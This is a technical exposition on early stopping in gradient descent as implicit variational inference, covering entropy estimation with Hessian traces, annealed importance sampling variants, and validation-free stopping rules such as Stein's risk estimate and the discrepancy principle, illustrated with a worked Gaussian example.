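| Criterion | Best s | Best time | Value at best time | Value at KL optimum | Value at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.25 | 0.154 | 0.160 | 0.160 | ∞ |
| Squared 2-Wasserstein distance | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.110 |
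| Excess squared error, infinitely many runs averaged | 0.1 | 0.256 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| Excess squared error, one run | 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.005 | 0.085 | 0.010 |

Some early stopping helps under every criterion in this example, since all the best stopping times are finite. But the best time for a single run is more than twice the KL-optimal time, and even an average of infinitely many runs stopped at the KL-optimal time predicts worse than the converged estimate.

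Because squared error ignores the width of a prediction, the log probability assigned to a new measurement is a fairer score for a method whose strength is representing uncertainty. The predictive distribution averaged over infinitely many runs is N(1 − s, 1 + s²), and the posterior's is N(0.9, 1.1). Relative to the posterior's prediction, the expected loss is 0.011 nats at the KL optimum and 0.007 at convergence. It is lowest, at 0.002, where s is about 0.11. Most of the uncertainty here comes from noise in the new measurement, so the width of qₜ matters little compared with the error in its mean.

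Maclaurin and colleagues note in their slides that as training continues, the entropy term becomes arbitrarily bad, but the predictions only become as bad as those of the maximum likelihood estimate. In the example, continuing to train from s = 0.05 raises the KL divergence from 1.37 to infinity, while the excess error rises by 0.005.

So far, predictions have been judged against the exact posterior. When they are judged against actual data, a distribution further from the posterior can predict better. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) compared approximate posteriors for simple linear regressions by the average log probability they gave to 10,000 new observations. In one experiment, they generated 100 observations whose noise varied with the input, then fitted a model that assumed constant noise. They took a Gaussian approximation very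 close to the exact posterior and widened it in stages. Each widening moved it further from the posterior, by both KL divergence and 2-Wasserstein distance, but improved its score on the new data.

The choice between these approximations affects what an analyst would conclude. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07, which is clear evidence of a positive relationship. The approximation with the best predictive score gave −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero.

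This can happen even when the model is correct. Deshpande and colleagues used the correct form of the model with only ten observations, and some of the widened approximations still predicted new data better than the exact posterior. With so few observations, the posterior's predictions can be far from the process that generates the data, and a wider distribution may happen to put more probability near the true parameters. Widening the approximation further eventually lowered its predictive score again. They expect the conflict between predicting well and matching the exact posterior to fade with enough data if the model is correct, but note that nearly every model of real data is wrong in some respect.

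Practitioners usually choose the stopping time by validation error. A low validation error shows that the checkpoint predicts well, but it is not evidence that the implicit distribution at that time is close to the posterior.

### The number of runs changes the best time

The excess error of an average of N runs is s²/N + (s − 0.1)². It is lowest at s = 0.1N/(N + 1), where it equals 0.01/(N + 1). The best stopping time is 0.333 for one run, 0.281 for an average of four, and 0.256 for an average of infinitely many. It gets earlier with more runs because averaging reduces the random spread that a single run can reduce only by training longer.

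Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, studied this dependence in practice. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starts whose predictions are averaged. For squared error and similar losses, the ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a measure of their disagreement. Settings that are best for one network can therefore be wrong for the ensemble. On image, graph, table and text classification tasks, they compared stopping each network by its own validation score with stopping all of them when the ensemble's score no longer improved. They report clear benefits from stopping them jointly.

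The joint rule was expected to allow longer training, because earlier theory suggested that slight overfitting by the members can help an ensemble. In the Gaussian example, however, averaging makes the best stopping time earlier. The direction of the shift depends on how the spread between runs changes during training.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained small language models repeatedly on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). The validation loss of a single model was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data and then rose. When they averaged the outputs of independently trained models, the loss reached its lowest point later and rose less afterward.

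The explanation comes from a simpler model that makes linear predictions from randomly chosen features of the input. When the model has as many parameters as training examples, the disagreement between separately trained copies grows late in training, in proportion to the square root of training time. Averaging the copies removes most of this error, so longer training becomes worthwhile. As the number of copies increases, the best stopping time grows as that number to the power 2/3 in one case and levels off in another.

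The copies in this theory all start at zero, so their spread comes from their different random features rather than from a starting distribution that training gradually compresses. The result still limits what we can conclude from the Gaussian example, where longer training always makes the runs agree more.

### Entropy lost as information learned

Maclaurin and colleagues relate the fall in entropy to the number of bits one would have to store to run the optimiser backwards and recover the starting point, which they interpret as the number of bits learned during training. Suppose a computer records θ on a grid with fixed spacing. By the time s has fallen to 0.25, about four neighbouring starting values have landed in each grid cell, so it takes two extra bits to tell which of them a run came from. A finite dataset contains only a finite amount of information about the parameters, so it makes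 sense to stop before the number of bits grows too large.

In the Gaussian example, each halving of s removes one bit of entropy. The exact posterior has 1.66 bits less entropy than the prior, but at the KL optimum training has removed 2 bits. Removing the extra third of a bit brings the mean closer to that of the posterior. Stopping after 1.66 bits would give the correct variance, but the mean would be 0.68 instead of 0.75.

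Gradient flow removes about 13 bits of entropy per unit of time for as long as it runs. The total reduction justified by the data grows only slowly as measurements are added. With 99 measurements instead of nine, the posterior's entropy would be 3.3 bits below the prior's.

Lost entropy measures how much the distribution has narrowed, and a distribution can narrow around the wrong value. Runs that contracted towards 5 instead of 1 would lose just as many bits. The minimum description length principle gives a fuller account. It ranks models by how briefly they let someone transmit the data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* describes a version in which a sender transmits the learned parameters and the corrections a receiver needs to reconstruct the data exactly. Choosing the parameters more precisely makes them take longer to describe but shortens the corrections.

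The variational lower bound has the same structure. The KL divergence from the prior is the code length of the parameters, and the negative expected log-likelihood is the code length of the corrections. Leaving out the scatter of the measurements, which adds the same length for every θ, the total is 2.31 bits for the exact posterior, 2.54 at the best stopping time (the KL optimum) and 12.98 for the untrained prior. The excess of 0.23 bits at the best stopping time over the exact posterior equals the KL divergence between the two distributions, 0.16 nats.

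Gradient descent on the likelihood reduces only the training loss, which is one of the two terms in the variational lower bound. The loss keeps falling throughout training, so it can't be used alone to tell when the bound is highest. Maclaurin and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not optimise the bound and that, in some sense, it produces a good approximating distribution "only by accident". Finding the best stopping time by this criterion requires estimating the other term, the entropy of the distribution, as well as the loss.

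## Measuring the lost entropy during a single run

The loss is easy to monitor during training. The entropy of qₜ is harder to measure because it depends on all the runs that could have happened, and a practitioner usually has only one. Even many finished runs would not help much with a neural network. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) notes that the number of samples needed for an accurate entropy estimate generally grows exponentially with the number of weights. Maclaurin and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking changes in entropy during a single run. They start from the entropy of the initial distribution, which is easy to calculate, and use the Hessian along the run to find how much each step stretches or squeezes the distribution at that point.

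### The estimator

Suppose the D parameters start as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ₀. Their entropy is

S[q₀] = (D/2)(1 + log 2π) + D log σ₀

At each step, the algorithm adds log |det(I − αH)|, calculated at the run's current parameters. The average of this quantity over all runs is the change in entropy. After T steps, adding the log joint probability of the data and the final parameters gives an estimate of the variational lower bound:

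log p(θ_T, x) + S[q₀] + Σₜ log |det(I − αH(θₜ))|

The sum runs over the T steps. If the update is one-to-one, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all random starts equals the variational lower bound. Each θₜ is an exact draw from qₜ, so each term has the right average. The terms depend on each other because they come from the same run, but the average of their sum is still the sum of their averages.

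A single estimate can be far from that average. In the one-parameter example with nine measurements, the curvature is the same everywhere, so every run gives the correct entropy and all the error comes from the log joint probability. The estimate has a standard deviation of 11.4 nats before training and 0.58 nats at the best stopping time, where the true bound is −0.39 nats. At that time, 56% of runs give an estimate above the log marginal likelihood, although the bound itself cannot exceed it.

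The estimated best stopping time also depends on where the run starts. The true bound peaks at time 0.154, but the estimate peaks at 0.110 for a run that starts at 0 and at 0.187 for one that starts at −1. About one run in six starts so close to the best-fitting value that its estimate is highest before the first step. For such a run, training reduces the entropy but hardly improves the fit.

In a neural network the curvature varies from place to place, so the entropy term also varies between runs. A run that ends in a narrow basin gives no information about the curvature in a wide one. Maclaurin and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate from one sample will sometimes have high variance, and they suggest averaging over several runs. Averaging N independent runs reduces the standard deviation of the estimate by a factor of √N.

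Replacing S[q₀] with −log q₀(θ₀), which has the same average, removes some of the estimate's variance without extra runs. Suppose 1,000 parameters have no effect on the predictions and keep their initial values, drawn from a standard Gaussian prior. Random variation in their log prior densities alone gives the original estimate a standard deviation of about 22 nats. The replacement cancels this variation exactly.

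### Replacing the determinant

Computing the determinant exactly takes operations proportional to D³. The largest network in Maclaurin and colleagues' experiments had two million parameters. Its Hessian has four trillion entries, which would fill 16 terabytes in single precision, and every step would need a new Hessian.

They replace the exact value with a lower bound that is much cheaper to estimate. The logarithm of the determinant is a sum of terms log(1 − αλᵢ), one for each curvature λᵢ, and

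log(1 − x) ≥ −x − x² for x < 0.68

Adding up these inequalities with x = αλᵢ gives

log |det(I − αH)| ≥ −α Tr(H) − α² Tr(HH)

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The second-order Taylor expansion of log(1 − x) is −x − x²/2, which is slightly too high for positive curvature and would overstate the remaining entropy. The inequality doubles the coefficient of x² to get a lower bound, though Maclaurin and colleagues call it a second-order Taylor expansion.

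| αλ | Exact change in entropy | −αλ − (αλ)² |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | −0.105 | −0.110 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.750 |
| 0.68 | −1.139 | −1.142 |
| 0.9 | −2.303 | −1.710 |
| 2 | 0 | −6 |

The inequality holds for all negative curvature but fails at αλ = 0.9. Maclaurin and colleagues argue that stable training keeps αλ below 1 and that a cautious step size then keeps the bound valid. But they also say that gradient descent becomes unstable only when αλ exceeds 2, so a stable run can violate both the 0.68 condition and the requirement that αλ stay below 1. When the largest curvature settles near αλ = 2, as Cai and colleagues describe, the approximation subtracts about 6 nats per step for a direction in which the local volume hardly changes.

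The approximation is good when the steps are small. In the one-parameter example, 15 steps of size 0.01 lower the entropy by 1.415 nats, and the approximation gives 1.472. With 150 steps of size 0.001, the error falls from 0.057 nats to 0.006.

### Estimating the traces with random vectors

Random vectors make it possible to estimate the traces without writing down the whole Hessian. Let r be a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product rᵀHr is the sum of Hᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ over all i and j. On average, rᵢrⱼ is 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are equal, so the average of rᵀHr is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is Tr(H).

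This only requires the product of the Hessian and a vector. One can compute it by taking the inner product of the gradient with r, holding r fixed, and differentiating the result. The cost is usually proportional to D, like that of an ordinary gradient. The algorithm draws r₀ and computes two more vectors:

r₁ = r₀ − αHr₀

r₂ = r₁ − αHr₁ = r₀ − 2αHr₀ + α²HHr₀

In the combination −2r₀ + 3r₁ − r₂, the terms in r₀ cancel, which leaves −αHr₀ − α²HHr₀. The estimate of the entropy change is therefore

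r₀ᵀ(−2r₀ + 3r₁ − r₂)

and its average is −α Tr(H) − α² Tr(HH), as required. Because the Hessian is symmetric, r₀ᵀHHr₀ is the squared length of Hr₀, so a single Hessian-vector product would also be enough.

The entries of r₀ must have variance 1. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025), which uses the same kind of estimate to train generative models, writes the condition as E[vvᵀ] = I. The algorithm Maclaurin and colleagues printed instead draws r₀ with the scale σ₀ of the initial weights, which conflicts with their derivation. If the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.1, the printed version would make the estimated entropy loss 100 times too small.

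The random vectors also add noise to the estimate. With one steep direction of curvature 9, one shallow direction of curvature 0.09 and a step size of 0.01, the estimate for one step averages −0.099 with a standard deviation of 0.139. Drawing new vectors at each step makes the errors partly cancel, so after 15 steps the summed estimate averages −1.49 with a standard deviation of 0.54. The relative error is much smaller when many directions have similar curvature, but not when a few steep ones dominate the sum.

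Maclaurin and colleagues contrast this calculation with the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior around its peak and requires the determinant of the Hessian itself. A nearly flat direction has a curvature close to zero, so the logarithm of that curvature is a large negative number. In I − αH, the same direction has a factor close to 1 and contributes almost nothing to the log determinant.

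### Random minibatches

The entropy formula still holds with minibatches if every possible run uses the same minibatches in the same order and the Hessian at each step comes from the same minibatch as the gradient. Maclaurin and colleagues call this argument "tendentious" and compare it to claiming that a pseudorandom sequence has only as much entropy as its seed. In practice, a new run would also draw new minibatches.

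Their second argument allows for that. Let q_b be the distribution of the final parameters when the minibatches arrive in a particular order b. With random orders, the overall distribution q is a mixture of all the q_b. The entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts, because

S[q] − average of S[q_b] = average of KL(q_b ‖ q) ≥ 0

The estimator averages the entropies of the parts, so it understates the entropy of the mixture. The expected log joint probability is the same whether it is averaged over the parts or computed for the mixture. On average, the estimate is therefore still a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, although a looser one.

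For example, suppose there are two equally likely orders. The estimator misses nothing if both lead to the same distribution, and misses log 2, or 0.69 nats, if they lead to distributions that don't overlap. Real training has a vast number of possible orders, so the missing entropy can be much larger. Late in training, minibatch noise can keep the actual distribution from shrinking while the estimated entropy continues to fall. In Schmid and Murray's experiment, an extreme case, all 800 copies started at one point, so the estimated entropy would be minus infinity throughout.

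### Momentum and added noise

Many optimisers use momentum, which means that they keep a velocity v for each parameter and let past gradients influence the current step:

v ← γv − α∇L(θ),  θ ← θ + v

The constant γ is often around 0.9. Each step multiplies the combined volume of parameters and velocities by γ for every parameter, whatever the curvature, so this volume is easy to track. But the variational lower bound requires the entropy of the parameters alone, which is the combined entropy minus the entropy of the velocities among runs that have reached the same θ. A single run gives only one velocity, so one would have to estimate the distribution, as Maclaurin and colleagues note in their slides. The same difficulty applies to Adam, a popular optimiser that also uses momentum.

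Deliberately added noise raises a similar problem. Maclaurin and colleagues point out that adding Gaussian noise to a point mass raises its entropy infinitely, while adding it to a broad distribution hardly changes the entropy. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.005 nats to a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, but 2.3 nats to one with standard deviation 0.01. We can't tell from the curvature at the current parameters which case applies. Salimans and colleagues had earlier handled random updates by training a second model to estimate where each step had come from, which requires an additional optimisation loop.

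### An update that preserves entropy

If one can estimate the bound, one can also look for optimisers that make it higher. One attempt is the modified gradient introduced earlier, which nearly stops parameters whose gradients are far below a threshold g₀:

g′ = g − g₀ tanh(g/g₀)

Differentiating this shows that the modification multiplies the curvature's effect on volume by tanh²(g/g₀). A gradient ten times the threshold keeps 90% of its size and nearly all of its effect on volume. A gradient equal to the threshold keeps 24% of its size and 58% of its effect on volume, and a gradient one tenth of the threshold keeps only 0.3% of its size and 1% of its effect.

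In the one-parameter example, ordinary gradient flow removes entropy at a constant rate. With the modified gradient, this rate falls towards zero as the gradient does. Close to the minimum, g′ is approximately g³/(3g₀²), so the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√t instead of exponentially. The distribution still contracts to a point, but far more slowly.

However, a parameter can have a small gradient even far from its optimum if the loss is shallow in that direction. Suppose both parameters in the two-parameter example start at 0, with best-fitting values of 1 and a threshold of 1. The threshold reduces the steep gradient from 9 to 8 and the shallow one from 0.09 to 0.00024, so the shallow parameter barely moves. This adds little to the KL divergence here, because the data hardly constrain that parameter, but a network may have many such parameters that together matter for its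 predictions.

Maclaurin and colleagues tested the modification on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A threshold of zero gives ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and they tried values up to 1,000. As the threshold rose, the network fitted both the training and test data less well, which they attribute to underfitting. But at intermediate thresholds, the estimated lower bound was higher than with ordinary training.

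Since a higher bound means a smaller KL divergence from the posterior, Maclaurin and colleagues conclude that the modified optimiser produced a better approximating distribution even though the trained network was worse. Part of the increase could also come from the approximation, because reducing the effect of the curvature shrinks the gap between the exact entropy change and the bound based on traces. The estimate could therefore rise somewhat even if the true KL divergence did not fall.

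The result agrees with the Gaussian example, in which a single run stopped at the KL optimum predicts worse than the converged estimate. Choosing the threshold by the bound alone would have given worse test performance than ordinary training. In their slides, Maclaurin and colleagues say that the bound would ideally match the test likelihood.

### Later methods

*Differentiable Annealed Importance Sampling and the Perils of Gradient Noise* (Zhang, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) and *MCMC Variational Inference via Uncorrected Hamiltonian Annealing* (Geffner and Domke, 2021) independently published a method that handles both momentum and added noise. Both papers start from annealed importance sampling, an older technique that moves random draws from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions that gradually give the likelihood more weight. Annealed importance sampling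 usually includes a step that accepts or rejects each proposed move. The new versions drop this step, which makes it possible to tune settings such as the step size by gradient descent.

Each move treats the parameters as the position of a ball rolling over a surface, with a partly or wholly random new velocity before the next move. If v is the velocity before a move and v̂ the velocity after it, the estimate of the bound after K moves is

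log p(θ_K, x) − log q₀(θ₀) + Σₖ [log π(v̂ₖ) − log π(vₖ₋₁)]

where π is the Gaussian distribution from which the random velocities come. No determinant appears because a move leaves the combined volume of positions and velocities unchanged. Changes in the volume of the positions show up as changes in speed. As Zhang and colleagues explain, when the distribution is contracting, the ball tends to roll downhill and speed up, so the sum is negative on average, just as the log-determinants usually are in gradient descent.

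The method compares whole paths, forwards and backwards, so it does not have to estimate the distribution of the parameters alone. The result falls below the log marginal likelihood by at least the KL divergence of the final parameters' distribution from the posterior.

For Bayesian linear regression with all the data at every step, Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to zero, in proportion to 1/√K with a suitable step size. With minibatches, the gap does not shrink to zero for any choice of step sizes, because gradient noise adds kinetic energy in proportion to the squared step size and these contributions accumulate over the path. Smaller steps would limit the total, but the draws would then stop short of the posterior. In simulations with 10,000 data points and minibatches of 100, the gap did not vanish under any step-size rule they tried. As in Maclaurin and colleagues' argument,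 minibatches leave the bound valid but can make it loose.

Jankowiak and Phan (2021), in *Surrogate Likelihoods for Variational Annealed Importance Sampling*, reduced this problem by guiding the moves with a fixed subset of the data and learning the subset's weights. They use random minibatches only in the final likelihood term, where they cause no accumulated error. On logistic regression problems with 50,000 training examples, eight moves guided by 256 points gave a better result than two moves using all the data, with about 2% of the computation. The method introduces an additional error that depends on how well the subset represents the full likelihood. Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *Resampling Gradients Vanish in Differentiable Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, noted that a few draws can also carry most of the weight in the 2021 method's final average, and added a step that resamples the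 draws along the way.

*S²AC* (Messaoud, Mokeddem and colleagues, 2024) applies the original volume calculation to a smaller problem in reinforcement learning, choosing actions at random while keeping their entropy high. It tracks the entropy of a group of candidate actions that move towards high-value choices while repelling one another, and keeps only the first-order trace term. For gradient descent, the same approximation would estimate the change in entropy as −αTr(H). When αλ is below 1 for every eigenvalue λ of H, this estimate is at least as high as the exact change, so the result would no longer be a guaranteed lower bound.

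On a Gaussian with a known entropy of 3.41, the formula gave the correct value for the repelling particles but not for Langevin or Hamiltonian samplers, whose updates are not one-to-one in the actions alone. It also failed for the repelling particles when their interaction range was too short, because the update was then no longer one-to-one.

*DEFlow* (2026) addresses this requirement by defining each step backwards, with an explicit formula that gives the old point from the new one. Two different starts therefore cannot produce the same endpoint, provided that the computer solves the equation for each step exactly. The method then adds up log-determinants along the path, as Maclaurin and colleagues do. Actions in tasks of this kind often have fewer than ten dimensions, as they do for four of the simulated robots in Messaoud and colleagues' experiments, so exact determinants take far less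 computation than they would for the weights of a neural network.

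## Choosing the stopping time from the training data alone

Holding out a validation set leaves fewer examples for training. Instead, one can estimate the variational lower bound from the training data during a run and keep the parameters from the step with the highest estimate. The same estimate can be used to compare networks, since the bound is on each network's marginal likelihood. Duvenaud and colleagues tested both uses.

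### Tests on house prices and handwritten digits

The stopping test used a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and no regularisation, trained on the Boston housing dataset, a small standard benchmark of house prices. The estimated bound peaked at about the same step as the test error reached its minimum, which is where one would have stopped using a large validation set. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one network on one dataset. In the Gaussian example, the estimated best stopping time varied widely with the starting point of the run.

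The estimated bound was less useful for comparing networks of different sizes. Duvenaud and colleagues trained networks with between 10 and 3,000 hidden units in the first layer on 50,000 MNIST digits. The likelihood of the test data was highest at 300 hidden units, but the bound began to fall above 30, so using it to choose the layer size would have given a layer a tenth of the best size.

They conjecture that the bound penalises entropy lost in parameters that mattered early in training but later stopped affecting the predictions. Suppose a hidden unit is useful at first, and the loss has a curvature of 9 along one of its incoming weights. By time 0.256, the spread of that weight across runs has shrunk to a tenth of its starting value, which reduces its entropy by 2.3 nats. If training then reduces the unit's outgoing weights to zero, the incoming weight no longer affects the predictions,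 so its posterior is as broad as its prior. But its gradient is also zero, so its distribution across runs stays narrow. A thousand such weights would lower the bound by 2,300 nats without changing any prediction.

The runs in this example have become alike in that direction, so the approximating distribution is too narrow. Duvenaud and colleagues describe this as a case where the entropy could be underestimated, but a more accurate estimate of the entropy would not help.

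The bound equals the log marginal likelihood minus the KL divergence from the posterior, and both terms change with network size. The bound may have fallen for networks with more than 30 units because the approximation got worse, as the conjecture implies, or because the marginal likelihood fell.

### A penalty without a limit

Parameters that stay relevant cause a similar problem, because their entropy keeps falling after the predictions have almost stopped changing. With 1,000 directions like the one in the Gaussian example, training from time 1 to time 2 would lower the bound by 9,000 nats. If two networks train for the same number of steps, the one that converges faster can therefore have a much lower bound even when their predictions are equally good.

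Duvenaud and colleagues suggest that the bound is probably a better guide to prediction when the implicit distribution still has moderate entropy. They present the experiments as a proof of concept and conclude that in practice the bound "doesn't beat the gold standard of cross-validation".

### Stein's unbiased risk estimate

Statisticians have other stopping rules that need no validation data, and one of them uses the same matrix as the entropy calculation. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, describe it for kernel regression, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a similarity function called a kernel. Suppose there are n targets, collected in a list y, and each equals the true function's value plus independent noise with variance σ². Let K be the matrix of similarities between the training inputs,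 divided by n. If training starts from zero with step size α, the residuals (the differences between targets and predictions) after t steps are Mₜy, up to sign, where

Mₜ = (I − αK)ᵗ

Stein's unbiased risk estimate is

Rₜ = (1/n) [‖Mₜy‖² + nσ² − 2σ² Tr(Mₜ)]

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The term ‖Mₜy‖² is the sum of squared training errors, which falls throughout training. The remaining terms correct for the noise that the model has fitted. Averaged over the noise, Rₜ equals the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and the true function at the training inputs. The rule stops when Rₜ first starts to rise.

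Duvenaud and colleagues observe that Mₜ is the Jacobian of the whole training run. The lower bound uses the logarithm of its determinant, while Stein's estimate uses its trace. If training has shrunk the spread in some direction to a fraction s of its initial value, that direction contributes log s to the entropy and −2σ²s to the expression in brackets. As s falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the entropy drops by 4.6 nats, but the correction for fitted noise increases by only 0.02σ². The correction's total increase cannot exceed 2nσ², so Stein's estimate avoids the unlimited penalty.

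In the Gaussian example, a run that starts at zero has a squared training error of 9s² plus a constant, and Stein's estimate is lowest where 9s² − 2s is lowest, at s = 1/9 and time 0.244. The mean of the implicit distribution matches the posterior mean slightly later, at time 0.256. The times differ slightly because Stein's rule uses the squared average of the measurements, 1, while the Bayesian calculation uses its expected value under the prior, 10/9. If the squared average had been 10/9, the times would have been the same. If the average had been below 1/3, Stein's rule would have stopped the run at time zero.

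The rule therefore comes close to the posterior mean without a prior, but it provides no distribution around that mean. It also requires the noise variance. With an assumed variance of 2 instead of 1, it would stop at time 0.167. Duvenaud and colleagues note that the rule applies only to regression with independent noise and may not be suitable for choosing other settings. Raskutti and colleagues knew of no theoretical guarantee for the rule and included it only as a comparison for their own.

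### Balancing bias against noise

Their own rule limits the error from two sources. Stopping early leaves part of the true function unlearned, which is bias, while training longer fits more of the noise. Let η be the sum of the step sizes so far and λᵢ the eigenvalues of K. After rearrangement, their rule stops just before

(σ²/n) Σᵢ min(1, ηλᵢ) > 1/(4e²η)

where e is about 2.718. The sum on the left roughly counts the directions that training has already fitted, each of which brings in some noise. The right side is proportional to a limit on the remaining bias, which holds if the true function belongs to the class associated with the kernel and is not too large. The formula contains the inputs and the noise variance but not the targets themselves, so one could work out the stopping time in advance if the variance were known.

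Raskutti and colleagues prove that the rule is minimax-optimal for several kinds of kernel, meaning that no other method's worst-case error falls at a faster rate as the amount of data grows. The guarantee ignores constant factors, which can matter a lot in small problems. In the Gaussian example, the rule stops at time 0.061, when the estimate has moved only 42% of the way to the average of the measurements.

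They compared the rules in simulations with 10 to 300 observations of a V-shaped function, using 10,000 random draws of the noise at each sample size. With more than 50 observations, their rule had lower error than either Stein's rule or a rule that held out half the data. Half is a lot of data to hold out, however, and the true function belonged to the class that their rule assumes. They acknowledge that the other two methods may be more robust when this assumption is wrong.

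### Stopping at the noise level

The discrepancy principle is simpler. A model that fits the data more closely than the noise allows must be fitting some of the noise, so training should stop once the residuals are about as large as the noise. For a linear model with predictions Xθ, it stops at the first step k where

‖Xθₖ − y‖ ≤ C√n δ

Here δ is the noise level per observation and C is a safety factor above 1.

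In the Gaussian example, the sum of squared residuals is 9s² plus the scatter of the nine measurements around their own average. The scatter is 8 on average. With δ = 1 and no safety factor, the threshold for the sum is 9, so if the scatter is 8, the rule stops training at s = 1/3, or time 0.122. But the scatter exceeds 9 in about a third of datasets, and then training never stops. A safety factor of 4/3 raises the threshold to 16 and reduces this failure rate to about 4%, but with a scatter of 8, the rule then stops training at s = 0.94, when it has barely begun. With more observations, the scatter varies less relative to its average, so a smaller safety factor is enough.

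Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, extended the guarantees for this rule to stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size and one randomly chosen example per step. This is difficult because the residual determines both when training stops and how strongly the random choice of examples disturbs the parameters. Earlier work on plain stochastic gradient descent had shown that the rule eventually stops training, but not how large the error is at that point.

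They assume that the noise has a known upper limit, ‖noise‖ ≤ √n δ, and that the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n fall at least as fast as j^−β for some β above 1, where j is an eigenvalue's rank. They also describe the difference between the starting point and the true parameters by its size, ρ, and by a smoothness r, which is higher when more of the difference lies in directions that the data determine well. If 2r is below 1 − 1/β and the step size is small enough, the expected squared error of the parameters at the stopping time is at most a constant times

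ρ^(2/(2r+1)) δ^(4r/(2r+1))

For r = 1/4, halving the noise level lowers this limit by 37%. The rate is minimax-optimal if the constant stays bounded and the data have an eigenvalue of about the right size. The rule adapts to the difficulty of the problem without the user needing to know r or ρ.

Choosing examples at random also requires a larger safety factor C. For ordinary gradient descent, any C above 1 is enough in theory. Jahn and colleagues require C to exceed 1/(1 − ν), where ν increases with the step size and may be at most 1/4, so this lower bound can be as high as 4/3. In their simulations, a C only slightly above 1 could delay stopping considerably or prevent it within the allotted steps.

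The noise level is often unknown. Jahn and colleagues cite a result that, for worst-case noise, no stopping rule can converge to the truth without using this level, although some rules can when the noise is random. *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (Averyanov, 2020) proves that a version of the discrepancy principle for kernel regression is also minimax-optimal. In simulations, this version performed about as well as cross-validation. All these results concern squared error and models whose predictions are linear in their parameters, so they offer no guarantee for a neural network that classifies images.

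### A training path made of posteriors

The rules above choose a good point estimate. Tienstra (2024), in *Early Stopping for Ensemble Kalman-Bucy Inversion*, applies the discrepancy principle to a different training procedure, in which every stopping time corresponds to an exact posterior. The procedure moves a group of parameter values together, using the spread of the group to set the size of each movement. In the Gaussian example, a member θ of an infinitely large group follows

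dθ/dt = 9vₜ [1 − (θ + mₜ)/2]

where mₜ and vₜ are the group's current mean and variance. Averaging over the group shows that the mean approaches 1 at a rate of 9vₜ. Subtracting this average shows that each member's distance from the mean shrinks at only half that rate. Under gradient flow the two rates are equal, which is why no stopping time matched both the posterior mean and the posterior variance.

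If the group starts from a prior with variance 1, then at time t its mean equals the posterior mean for a prior with variance t. Multiplying the group's variance by t gives the corresponding posterior variance. Choosing when to stop is therefore the same as choosing the variance of the prior.

| Time, and matching prior variance | Mean | Variance of the group | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
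| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.110 |
| No stopping | 1 | 0 | 0.111 |

At time 1 the result is the posterior from the earlier sections, N(0.9, 0.1). If training never stops, the group still collapses to a point, but the rescaled variance approaches 1/9, the posterior variance under a completely uninformative prior. Training for too long therefore removes the influence of the prior without shrinking the posterior variance to zero.

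Tienstra studies linear problems in which the data determine some directions much less precisely than others. The signal in direction i is multiplied by roughly i^−p, the prior variance falls as i^(−1−2α), and β now measures the smoothness of the true signal. If β is below 1 + 2α + 2p, the posterior at the stopping time contracts around the truth at the minimax-optimal rate, n^(−β/(2β+2p+1)). With p = 1/2 and β = 1, for example, 16 times as much data halves the typical distance from the truth. For a finite group, the guarantee requires the stricter condition β ≤ 2α + 1 and a group that grows with the amount of data.

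A 95% credible region contains 95% of the posterior probability, and its coverage is the proportion of repeated datasets for which it contains the true signal. Tienstra proves that, for true signals of a particular form, coverage approaches 100% as the data increase, so the regions are wider than they need to be. Stopping too early would correspond to a prior that is too narrow, and coverage could then fall towards zero for some signals.

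Tienstra tested the method on three signals with 100 coefficients each and reports correct coverage over 100 simulations. The average stopping times were 32.48, 35.52 and 40. The last equals the maximum run length (1,000 steps of 0.04), so it may reflect that limit rather than the stopping rule. Estimating the spread correctly required a group of 90 for these 100 coefficients, which suggests the method would need a great deal of computation for a network with millions of weights. The method is exact only for linear models.

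### Training speed and the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is also related to how quickly a model learns. The probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each data point after seeing the ones before it:

log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

In the coin example from the background section, the model assigns a probability of 0.65 to the first head, 0.685 to the second after one head, and 0.716 to the third after two. The product is 0.3185, the marginal likelihood calculated earlier. The losses are the negative logarithms of these probabilities: 0.431, 0.379 and 0.334. A model whose losses fall faster as data arrive has a smaller total loss, provided that its initial losses are no worse.

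Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, use this relationship to estimate the marginal likelihood. For each data point, they draw parameters from the posterior given the earlier points and record the log-likelihood of the new point. The expected sum of these log-likelihoods is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. For the coin, the bound is −1.217 and the true value is −1.144. The gap is the sum of the KL divergences between each posterior and the next, so it is large when individual data points change the posterior a lot. Averaging the likelihood over several draws before taking the logarithm reduces the gap.

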